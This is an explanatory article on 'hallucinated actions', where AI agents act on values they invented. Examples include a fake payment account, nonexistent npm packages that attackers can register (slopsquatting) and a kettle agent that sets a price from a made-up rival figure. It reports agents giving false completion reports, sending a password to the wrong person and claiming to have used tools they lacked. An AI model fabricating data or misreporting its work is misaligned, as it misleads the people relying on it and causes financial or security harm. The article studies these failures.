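# Hallucinated actions: how data an AI agent makes up becomes a real-world effect

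## What is a hallucinated action?

A hallucinated action is an operation that an AI agent carries out based on data it made up. Language models have always produced some confident false statements, which are now commonly called "hallucinations". Once developers gave the models tools for sending messages, changing prices and installing programs, a false statement could become a command to other software.

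In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes react-codeshift, a code package that nobody had published until Eriksen claimed the name himself. Its download figures suggest that coding agents were trying to install it.

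### Two kinds of hallucination

Model output can contradict facts about the world, as when a model cites a book that doesn't exist. It can also contradict information the model was given, as when a tool returns a stock count of 14 and the model writes 40. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), calls the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench*, a set of tests for agents by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), makes much the same distinction using the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic".

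Either fault can occur without the other. An agent that copies a wrong price from a neglected database is faithful to its context but wrong about the world, while an agent that guesses the right price has said something true without support. The problem is often missing support more than open contradiction. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated office was asking a colleague for approval to delete some code repositories when a question came up that its task did not cover. It answered "1-2 weeks", a figure that nothing in its context supported.

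Checking whether a value came from what a model received is easier than checking whether a statement is true of the world. Developers can record everything the model receives, and a program can compare the value with that record. Checking a statement about the world requires a source outside the record. A test of whether a value traces back to a real tool result or instruction is called a provenance check.

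### Agents, tool calls and invented values

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses again. A tool call is a structured request from the model to a program, made up of a tool name and arguments, which are the values the model fills in. In `set_price(item="cola", price=3.00)`, the tool is `set_price` and the arguments are the item and the price.

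Calls that only fetch information are reads. A write changes something outside the model, such as a price, a record, a payment or an installed program. The shop agent in Project Vend could search the web for products, which is a read, and change prices on the shop's checkout system, which is a write. Sending a message to a customer is also a write, because the message reaches someone outside the model.

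An invented value is data that the model produced without any source in its instructions, its tool results or the world. The world counts as a source because a model can recall real things without looking them up. For example, a model that installs a famous package from memory hasn't invented the name, because the package is real and the model learned its name from real text. A hallucinated action is an operation whose target or content is based on an invented value. The made-up payment account was a target, and a made-up price would be content.

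Many bad actions fall outside this definition, and Zhang and colleagues also treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. An agent may press the wrong button because it doesn't know the software, plan its steps in an impossible order, or lose track of something that happened too long ago to fit in its working text. Their category is wider than the definition above, because it includes any action unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the interaction or the agent's current observations. They count repeating a finished step, for example, even if no data is made up. Lin and colleagues use a still wider definition that includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" at any stage of an agent's work, which makes it hard to say which agent errors would not be hallucinations. A reader who compares published rates has to know which definition was used for each.

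### The agent loop

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to start selling a new drink at the supplier's price plus 20%. The model plans to find the supplier's price, calculate the new price, and set it in the checkout. It first makes a call to search the supplier's catalogue. The result comes back as text and is added to the text the model already has. The model uses all of this text to choose its next call, which, if all has gone well, sets the correct price in the checkout.

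Lin and colleagues express the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting without full sight of the situation. Let g be the goal, s_t the true state of the world at step t, and b_t the agent's "belief state", its internal picture of that world. For a language model much of b_t is simply text: the instructions, the earlier calls, their results and any notes. In slightly shortened form, each turn of the loop then runs:

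- **Plan:** p_t = Φ(b_t, g)
- **Call:** a_t = E(b_t, p_t)
- **Change in the world:** s_{t+1} is a random draw from T(s_t, a_t)
- **Result:** o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)
- **Update:** b_{t+1} combines the old b_t with the call a_t, the result o_{t+1}, a feedback score and the agent's stored memory

Here Φ, E, T and Z stand for whatever procedure performs each step. The true state s_t does not appear in the first two lines, so the agent plans and acts from b_t alone. If the catalogue search returned no price and the model supplied one anyway, the invented figure passes into the call exactly as a real one would. The world then changes in response to that call. Because a_t is also an input to the update, the next plan starts from a record that already contains the invented figure.

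The third line involves chance because commands do not always work. Lin and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn off the lights, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing because of a network delay or a system error. The agent can learn which happened only by reading the result.

### Packages, dependencies and registries

Installing software is a write with unusually large consequences, because software is itself a set of instructions to the computer. A package is a named bundle of reusable code that a developer or an agent installs with one command. Packages often need other packages, called dependencies, which the installer also fetches. The installer gets them all from a registry, which is a public index of packages. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

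A package installer usually finds a package by its name. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails, but otherwise the installer downloads whatever the person who registered it uploaded. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) studied package hallucinations, in which a language model recommends a package that does not exist. Slopsquatting is registering a name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who follows the model's recommendation installs the attacker's code. The word comes from typosquatting, an older trick of registering a name close to a real one to catch typing errors.

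Whether installing a package immediately runs a stranger's code depends on the installer and the form of the package. The documentation for pip, Python's standard installer, warns in *Secure installs* that by default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The risk during installation comes from source distributions, which the user's own machine has to build. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that an older but still common kind contains a file named setup.py, which pip executes when it builds, installs or even just downloads the package, so a download that looks like a read can run a program. Python's maintainers regard this as known behaviour, and a pip security notice of July 2026, carried by Openwall (2026), describes installing source distributions from an untrusted index as "already an unsafe operation". A wheel is prebuilt, so it needs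 no build step, and its code normally runs only when a program uses it.

Until 2026, the JavaScript command `npm install` automatically ran any installation scripts that a dependency contained. According to GitHub (2026), the company that runs npm, attackers had used those scripts to steal credentials as soon as a package was installed, before anyone used it. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that version 12 of npm runs such scripts only if the user has allowed them. This reduces the danger, but older versions still run the scripts automatically, users can approve scripts, and the package's main code still runs when a program loads it. A companion command, npx, also fetches a package and runs it in one step.

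Anyone can publish on PyPI. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) require a valid email address and a username to open an account, but not a real name. They make uploaders solely responsible for their content and let the operator refuse or remove it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts roughly 700 to 800 new projects a day and describes a defence that works mainly after publication. Outside researchers scan packages, users report malware, and PyPI quarantines it. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages. PyPI has recently added checks before publication, but they concern file formats, the length of version numbers and disposable email addresses.

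Even a short delay in removing a malicious package can cause harm. When attackers slipped malicious releases into litellm, an established Python package, PyPI quarantined them two and a half hours after upload. By then, users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times, and thirteen people had reported the problem. A new package with an obscure name would have far fewer downloads, but probably also fewer people watching it.

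Spracklen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that uploads to both registries were anonymous and free of rigorous oversight. That is now partly out of date for npm. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), an automatic scan has checked each newly published package for malware since July 2026, before anyone can install it. The scan usually finishes within about five minutes, and npm then releases the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. A harmless package could presumably pass the scan under any free name, and names still go to whoever registers them first.

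### How this differs from a chatbot's mistake

When a chatbot states something false, a person reads it and decides what to do. The person may believe it, and people do get hurt that way, but they have a chance to check it first. When an agent makes something up, the false content is already the input to the next operation. The receiving program gets a price or package name in the right format and executes the request.

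The npx command has a safeguard for people that can disappear when an agent runs it. Before installing a package that the project doesn't already have, npx prompts for confirmation, which npm's documentation describes as protection against mistyped names. According to the same documentation, when no interactive terminal is attached, npx proceeds as if the user had confirmed. An agent that runs commands in the background may therefore never trigger the prompt. Eriksen complains that when the prompt does appear, agents simply approve it, as most people would.

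In their survey, Lin and colleagues list three ways in which agents' hallucinations differ from those of a plain language model: they come in more types, pass through more steps before anyone sees them, and have more severe consequences. They argue this from how agents work and give no measurements. The second difference seems the most secure, because each turn of an agent's loop feeds the next. The third depends on the agent's tools, since an agent that can only search and summarise is not much more dangerous than a chatbot.

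The contrast is also imperfect. The shop's customers were people, and they read the false payment details before they could act on them. But they had no obvious reason to doubt the details, because the shop itself sent the message and the request was one that shops normally make. Anthropic reports the false instruction but does not say whether anyone paid.

### Outdated data, deception and false reports

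An agent that sets today's price from last week's catalogue makes a mistake with real data. The price has a source, so it would pass a provenance check, and the remedy is to read the catalogue again. The distinction between outdated and made-up data is less clear for packages. Spracklen and colleagues counted a package name as hallucinated when it was missing from the registry's master list. A package that once existed but no longer does would also count, even though the model had learned the name from real data.

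Deception is a different failure because the false content comes from somebody else. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping an agent will obey them. Zhang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their tests and use situations that arise without an adversary, and Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucination as an error that originates within the agent. Both failures can still occur in the same case. One model may write an invented package name into a skill, a downloadable set of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, as happened with react-codeshift. The next agent to load the skill only follows its instructions, and a provenance check on that agent alone would find a valid source for the name. Installing the package is still a hallucinated action because a model made up the name. If an attacker has registered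 the name in the meantime, the agent has also been deceived.

Agents also report work they have not done. If an agent says it has finished a backup that doesn't exist, and nobody relies on the report, the error is the same kind a chatbot makes. The false report becomes part of a hallucinated action once it leads a colleague to delete the original files or another program to start the next job. The agent itself may also rely on its own false report. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated workplace that had to message two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's conversation, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent carried on as though the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

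## How does an invented value end up in a live system?

An invented value usually reaches a live system when an agent lacks a piece of data, makes up a value and puts it in a correctly formed tool call. The receiving program carries out the call and returns a confirmation, and the agent's later steps build on the result.

### A worked example

A hypothetical shop charges $40 for a kettle that costs it $28. Its AI agent has instructions to keep the price 2% below a rival's, so each morning it opens the rival's web page, calculates a price and sends it to the checkout. One morning the page fails to load.

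1. The agent's record now has a gap where the rival's price should be.
2. The agent supplies $27.50. The figure is plausible for a kettle, but it comes from no page, instruction or record.
3. The agent takes off 2%, which gives $26.95, and makes the call `set_price(item="kettle", price=26.95)`.
4. The checkout stores the new price, and the shop loses $1.05 on every kettle it sells.
5. The checkout returns a confirmation with the status "ok" and the price 26.95, which the agent adds to its record.
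6. The agent writes an advert for the new price, saves "rival: $27.50" in its notes and reports to the owner that the kettle is 2% cheaper than the rival's.

No step after the first produces an error message. The arithmetic is correct. The checkout requires the name of an item in stock and a positive number, and the call supplies both. A misspelt item or a price written in words would have caused an error, but 26.95 is a valid number, and the call has no field for where a price came from. A rule against selling below cost would have stopped this call, but not one with an invented price of $31.

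### The gap

Whether the agent invents a price depends a lot on how the rival's page fails. If the web tool returns an error, the agent's record shows plainly that there is no price. If the page loads without its price box, the tool reports success and the agent has to notice that the price is missing. In the tests reported in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), the main model gave no dishonest answers when a tool reported an error, but up to 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success without a usable value.

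Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a less complete split. They gave four agents multi-step tasks on real files and databases and made one tool fail. The agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs after a tool returned partial data, and in 13.9% after a network error. An error message therefore lowers the risk for the kettle shop without removing it. The results may differ because Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value from a single tool, so the model had little else to build an answer from.

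Some of these wrong answers are not strictly invented. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' examples, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Every number in its sum came from a tool, so the answer would pass a provenance check. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it.

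The same study suggests that agents tend to make something up soon after a tool fails, rather than after many retries as their steps run out. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. If the kettle agent is typical, it would supply the $27.50 soon after the page first failed.

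### The call and its confirmation

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how one wrong argument in a tool call affects the rest of a run. Seven models each did the same tasks twice, using simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In one run, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or another patient's identifier. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued the task.

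The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. In pairs where all the altered run's calls passed the tools' format checks, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The second comparison is weaker evidence of cause because it selects pairs by how the altered run went. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, were mostly small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may recover more often. Gurram also supplied the wrong value himself, so the experiment starts one step later than the kettle example.

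The damage was hard to see from the final answers. A panel of three language models graded the same pairs and found an increase in errors of only 2.5 percentage points. The panel compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and had no record of the correct temperature. The kettle shop's owner is in much the same position when reading the agent's report, which describes the right task and contains a price.

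The checkout correctly confirms that the kettle now costs $26.95, but that doesn't show what the rival charges, which is what the agent needed to know. Reading the price back from the checkout would return $26.95 again. Because the figure now appears in a tool result, a provenance check on the advert would find the price in the checkout and pass it, unless the check also traced how the price got there.

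Agents sometimes give a tool's output more weight than their own correct reading. *ToolGate* (2026) reports a test of agents that answer questions about images, which recorded their answers before and after a tool call. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer and the tool returned a wrong result. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%) and kept the right one in the rest. Those agents had the image to compare with the tool's output, but the kettle agent has nothing comparable because the page never loaded.

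### Loud and silent errors

The invented price is only one of several kinds of error an agent can make. Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations into five types by the stage at which they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. They divide execution into choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, which makes six categories in total. They do not say which errors set off an alarm, so the last column below is an inference from how software normally responds. The kettle examples are again made up.

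| Where the error enters | Example | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent takes 2% off the shop's own price instead of the rival's | Silent |
| Perception | It reads $37.50 in a blurred screenshot as $27.50 | Silent |
| Memory | It retrieves the rival's price for a smaller kettle | Silent |
| Tool choice | It calls a tool that does not exist, or a real one that reprices the whole shop | Loud if the tool does not exist, otherwise silent |
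| Tool arguments | It leaves out the price, or supplies an invented one | Loud if the argument is missing or malformed, silent if it is valid |
| Communication | A second agent passes on $27.50 as the rival's price | Silent |

The kettle error belongs in the fifth row. Lin and colleagues describe such cases, in which an agent with an incomplete plan may "fabricate parameter values, falsely believing that the tool call is valid". The types overlap, so the error would also count as a reasoning error if the $27.50 first appeared in the agent's plan.

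Obvious errors, such as malformed calls, are often harmless because the call never runs. In Gurram's experiment, GPT-4o-mini sent at least one malformed call in 79 of 175 altered runs and carried out no call in 95. Swapping an argument barely changed its results, which made the model look robust when it was only bad at using the tools.

Agents find it harder to recover from silent errors than from explicit ones. *Tools Fail* (2024) noted that most tool failures come without an error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks that end in an action, such as sending an email or booking a flight, and made tools fail along the way. Some tools returned an explicit error, such as "not found", while others returned well-formed but nonsensical data, such as a negative stock count. The agents' recovery rate was around 37% lower when the failure was silent, which the researchers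 attributed to too much trust in tool outputs. The tests included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem affects recent models too.

Whether a mistake produces a visible error also depends on the program that receives the call. A made-up filter name in a database search should produce an error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one such name, returned the count for the whole collection and reported success. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high. An agent that invents a filter name may therefore get back a real count, but of the whole collection rather than the records it meant to search for.

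An invented package name can even change from loud to silent, since the install command stops failing once somebody registers the name.

### How errors add up over a long task

Even a small chance of error at each step becomes considerable over a long task. If each step goes wrong with probability p, it goes right with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n of them go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

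1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 50, this gives about 39%. With ten steps the chance is just under 10%, and it passes 50% at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over fifty steps to about 5%. The 1% is illustrative, not a measured rate of invention.

The formula assumes that an error at one step has no effect on the next, but agents' errors do seem to affect later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain some of that gap, since they would cause both the first failure and the next.

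There is also evidence that mistakes in a model's own record lead to more mistakes, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The researchers read failed runs from three sets of agent tests and estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled this pattern. They caution that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

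If errors cluster, fewer runs go wrong than the formula predicts, but each of those runs contains more errors. Suppose errors still average 1% per step but all occur in one run out of ten, where the rate is 10% per step. Over fifty steps, only about 10% of runs would contain an error, instead of 39%, but those runs would average about five errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar pattern of runs that either go well or fail completely. It treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law.

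The formula also doesn't account for correction. An agent that notices a wrong price and looks it up again still counts as having made an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a contaminated run has a probability r of recovering and a probability b of failing for good. If both stay constant, the chance that it fails before it recovers is b/(b + r). If r is 20%, one contaminated run in five fails when b is 5%, and three in four fail when b is 60%.

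The study concludes that survival over a long run depends mainly on r, and so on whether the agent detects its errors. For agents that write to live systems, b may matter just as much. An agent that only gathers material for a report can carry a wrong figure for many steps and might correct it at any of them. The kettle agent sends its invented price to the checkout almost at once, and the first sale below cost may come minutes later.

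### When agents recover

Agents often recover from bad data, at least when answering questions. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes an experiment with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several encyclopedia articles. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. They altered 3,175 runs across three models, and 87.5% of the runs they judged still reached the right answer. In 54.8%, the agent did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

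GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time, depending on the kind of alteration, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered 71–78% of the time. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written. An invented price of $27.50 is closer to the second case, since it looks like any other price.

These results are much more encouraging than Gurram's, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. HotpotQA asks about public facts, which a model may remember from training or find in another article. In Gurram's tests, a patient's record existed only in the simulated database, so an agent that had fetched the wrong record had to repeat the call to get the right one. The kettle shop is more like Gurram's tests, because the rival's current price may appear only on the rival's page.

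Errors can shrink when one agent hands its work to another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote an improved one. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the facts supported less. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrections of earlier errors, 21.3% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7.3% were errors that got worse.

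Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Besides fixing mistakes, the later agents deleted some claims and introduced errors into a few correct ones. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always third, so some of the improvement may come from LLaMA's lower score. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still improved, but by less, finishing at 0.326 and 0.338.

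The agents in those chains had to improve a text, but an agent later in a business process usually has a different job. If a second agent in the kettle shop writes the adverts, it takes the price from the checkout and has no reason to find out where that price came from.

Both experiments also measured text, where a wrong intermediate step does no harm if the final answer is right. A wrong write to a live system can have effects that a later correction doesn't undo. Suppose the rival's page loads again in the afternoon and shows $38. The agent sets the kettle's price to $37.24, as its instructions require, and an owner who checks the price that evening will find nothing wrong. But if customers bought 40 kettles before the correction, the shop has still lost $42 on them.

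Trying to recover from a fault can add unwanted writes. Dip and colleagues tested a simple remedy for unreliable tools, sending every call twice and using the second result. This helped when a fault cleared quickly, but it also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

The harm from an invented package name can be complete before the agent notices anything wrong. An agent might make up a name that an attacker has registered, install that package, find that it does not do the job, and replace it with a real one. The finished program may then work and contain no trace of the first package, but if the attacker included an installation script and the installer allowed it, the script has already run.

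## Why do models fill a gap instead of stopping?

When the rival's page failed to load, the kettle agent could have left the price alone and told the owner. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model makes up a value instead. Training and tests may reward guessing, output formats may require an answer, training for stronger reasoning may make models more likely to invent things, and instructions may push a model to finish even when it lacks a tool or fact it needs. Experiments support parts of each explanation, but most tested how models answer questions, not how agents write to live systems.

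### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess for the same reason students do in exams. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model knows the answers to 60. For each of the other 40, its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. If it answers "I don't know" to all 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 70, but it also makes about 30 false statements. Because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

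A penalty for errors changes the result. If each wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth on average:

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score from guessing is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example would average 40 points and score lower than the one that answers "I don't know". The kettle shop also has such a penalty, because a wrong price costs money and keeping yesterday's price for a few hours probably costs little.

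Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which models write software patches and pass only if the patched program works. An agent that reports it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

Scoring by accuracy can also make a useful safeguard look bad. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline whenever their two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but the published scores imply that its share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would keep the version without the safeguard, which made about three times as many errors.

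The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't prove that such tests made today's models guess. The researchers changed prompts and scoring but did not train any models. In its web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they encourage guessing.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. Adding a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that training rewards can change how often a model answers wrongly, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes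 from their rewards.

### How guessing begins

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of guessing to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier job of telling true statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random but plausible false ones, and say that the model accepts a statement if it gives it more than a set probability. Then:

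err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training text gives them. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

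For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". In a hypothetical case where a model sorts 40% of birthday statements wrongly and δ is 0.05, at least 74% of the birthday statements it produces will be false. The proof also gives a rough rule that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times in the training text.

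The rival's price on a particular morning is harder still, because it appears nowhere in the training text. But the bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, and later training can teach a model to decline. The bound also doesn't explain why different models often invent the same package names.

### Signals inside the model

A model may answer a question even when it contains signs that it can't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten small models, using questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer, and puzzles with a supporting document removed. The last two resemble the kettle agent's web page without a price. Just before each model produced its first word, the researchers compared the highest score it gave to any word that begins an answer with the highest score it gave to any word that begins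 a refusal, such as "I don't know".

On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. When an answerable question was randomly paired with an unanswerable one, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time, so they did contain some information about which questions they could answer. Nguyen and colleagues turned individual parts of the models up and down and found a small group that influenced whether the models answered. The parts that favoured answering acted early, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the parts that favoured declining even 1,000 times barely reduced the wrong attempts to answer.

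These interventions give causal evidence of how a model decides, but they don't show why training made it decide that way. The result is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument, since training that rewards guesses could leave the signals for declining too weak. Because 81% is well short of perfect, a model may sometimes have no usable sign that anything is missing.

### Formats that demand an answer

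The kettle shop's `set_price` call requires a price. In *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026), Menxhiqi and Marinova tested whether required fields encourage models to make things up. They asked models to recommend engineering software, such as programs for designing circuit boards, and counted a name as hallucinated if it wasn't on their list of 82 products. In some runs, the models had to answer in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and give a product name and an identifier for every recommendation.

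Requiring JSON output made the models hallucinate more often when they had no list of products to choose from. The average hallucination rate rose from 65.3% to 75.4% in models available in January 2026, and from 66.7% to 81.8% in the next set a month later. The rate rose in all six models, and most in GPT-5.2, from 60.3% to 85.4%.

The JSON format probably caused the measured rise, since the same models answered the same questions with and without it. Menxhiqi and Marinova hypothesize that required fields push a model to supply a name even when it has no suitable one, but they did not run the obvious test of letting the model leave the field empty.

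Most of the "hallucinated" names were also not made up. The researchers checked the 197 most common names missing from their list and found no invented products. By number of mentions, 59.3% were real products that the list left out, 22.6% were near matches to listed products, and 18.0% were general labels such as "Practical Tips". Their counting method may also explain part of the rise. In a check of 50 responses, their program missed 27 names in ordinary text and only one in JSON, so the true rate without JSON was probably higher than reported.

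On average, JSON did not raise the rate when the models also had the product list and product details. The rate fell from 11.0% without JSON to 6.8% with it in the older models, and from 8.1% to 7.5% in the newer ones. A required field therefore seems riskiest when the model has no real data to put in it, as when the kettle agent had no rival price.

The program that runs an agent can also encourage made-up results. In Gurram's tests, the program looked for a final answer before it looked for a tool call. If a model wrote both at once, the run ended before the tool could run, and the answer sometimes contained a result that no tool had returned. This pattern appeared in 462 of the 469 altered runs in which commercial models ran no tool. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this program and 93.5% with the model's built-in tool-calling method. The whole interface differed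 between the two setups, so we can't tell which feature mattered, but the gap shows that such failures don't come from the model alone.

### Training for stronger reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to do this makes it more likely to invent tools. They wrote requests that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as one that looks up the current time in a town. For each of 296 tools, one test gave the model no tools, and another gave it an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

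A user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant's address with a named tool, but the model had no tools. It claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Another language model judged whether each response was a hallucination, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

Yin and colleagues then trained two versions of that model to use tools, with the same data, rewards and settings. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. With no tools available, the original model hallucinated in 34.8% of cases, the version without reasoning in 41.4%, and the version with reasoning in 90.2%. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 54.7%, 63.6% and 100%. Reinforcement learning on school maths problems, which involved no tools, also raised both rates.

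The researchers describe reasoning only as "most closely associated" with the increase, but the design supports a causal conclusion for this model and training method, because the two versions differed only in the reasoning requirement. It doesn't show how reasoning causes the increase. The reasoning version also became much better at the training tasks, with an average reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28 for the other version, so it may simply have learned a stronger tendency to call tools.

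The other comparisons used existing models:

| Model | Form of reasoning | No tools: without → with reasoning | Irrelevant tool: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking mode switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
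| Qwen3-32B | Thinking mode switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Separate reasoning version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Separate reasoning version | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B | Separate reasoning version | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | Separate reasoning version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The rates rose in every pair, but by less than ten points in the largest models. Developers may change many things between a standard model and its reasoning version, so those pairs show only a correlation. The thinking-mode pairs isolate the effect of reasoning better, since each compares the same model with thinking on and off.

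Evidence from newer models is weaker. Menxhiqi and Marinova switched thinking on and off in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without JSON or any product information, the average hallucination rate was 66.7% with thinking off and 67.6% with it on. This doesn't refute Yin and colleagues' finding, because most of the names counted as hallucinations were real products and no tools were missing. Switching thinking on is also different from training a model to reason, and all three models may already have had such training. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect current models to show a jump like the one from 34.8% to 90.2%.

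### Missing tools and pressure to finish

Every request in Yin and colleagues' tests lacked the tool it needed, and all the models sometimes continued anyway. In each row of the table, this happened more often when the model had an irrelevant tool than when it had none. The instructions for the irrelevant-tool test allowed the model to keep calling functions until it had the final answer, which could have encouraged it to continue. But users also named the missing tool in one test and only described the task in the other, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the instruction, the extra tool or the wording made the difference.

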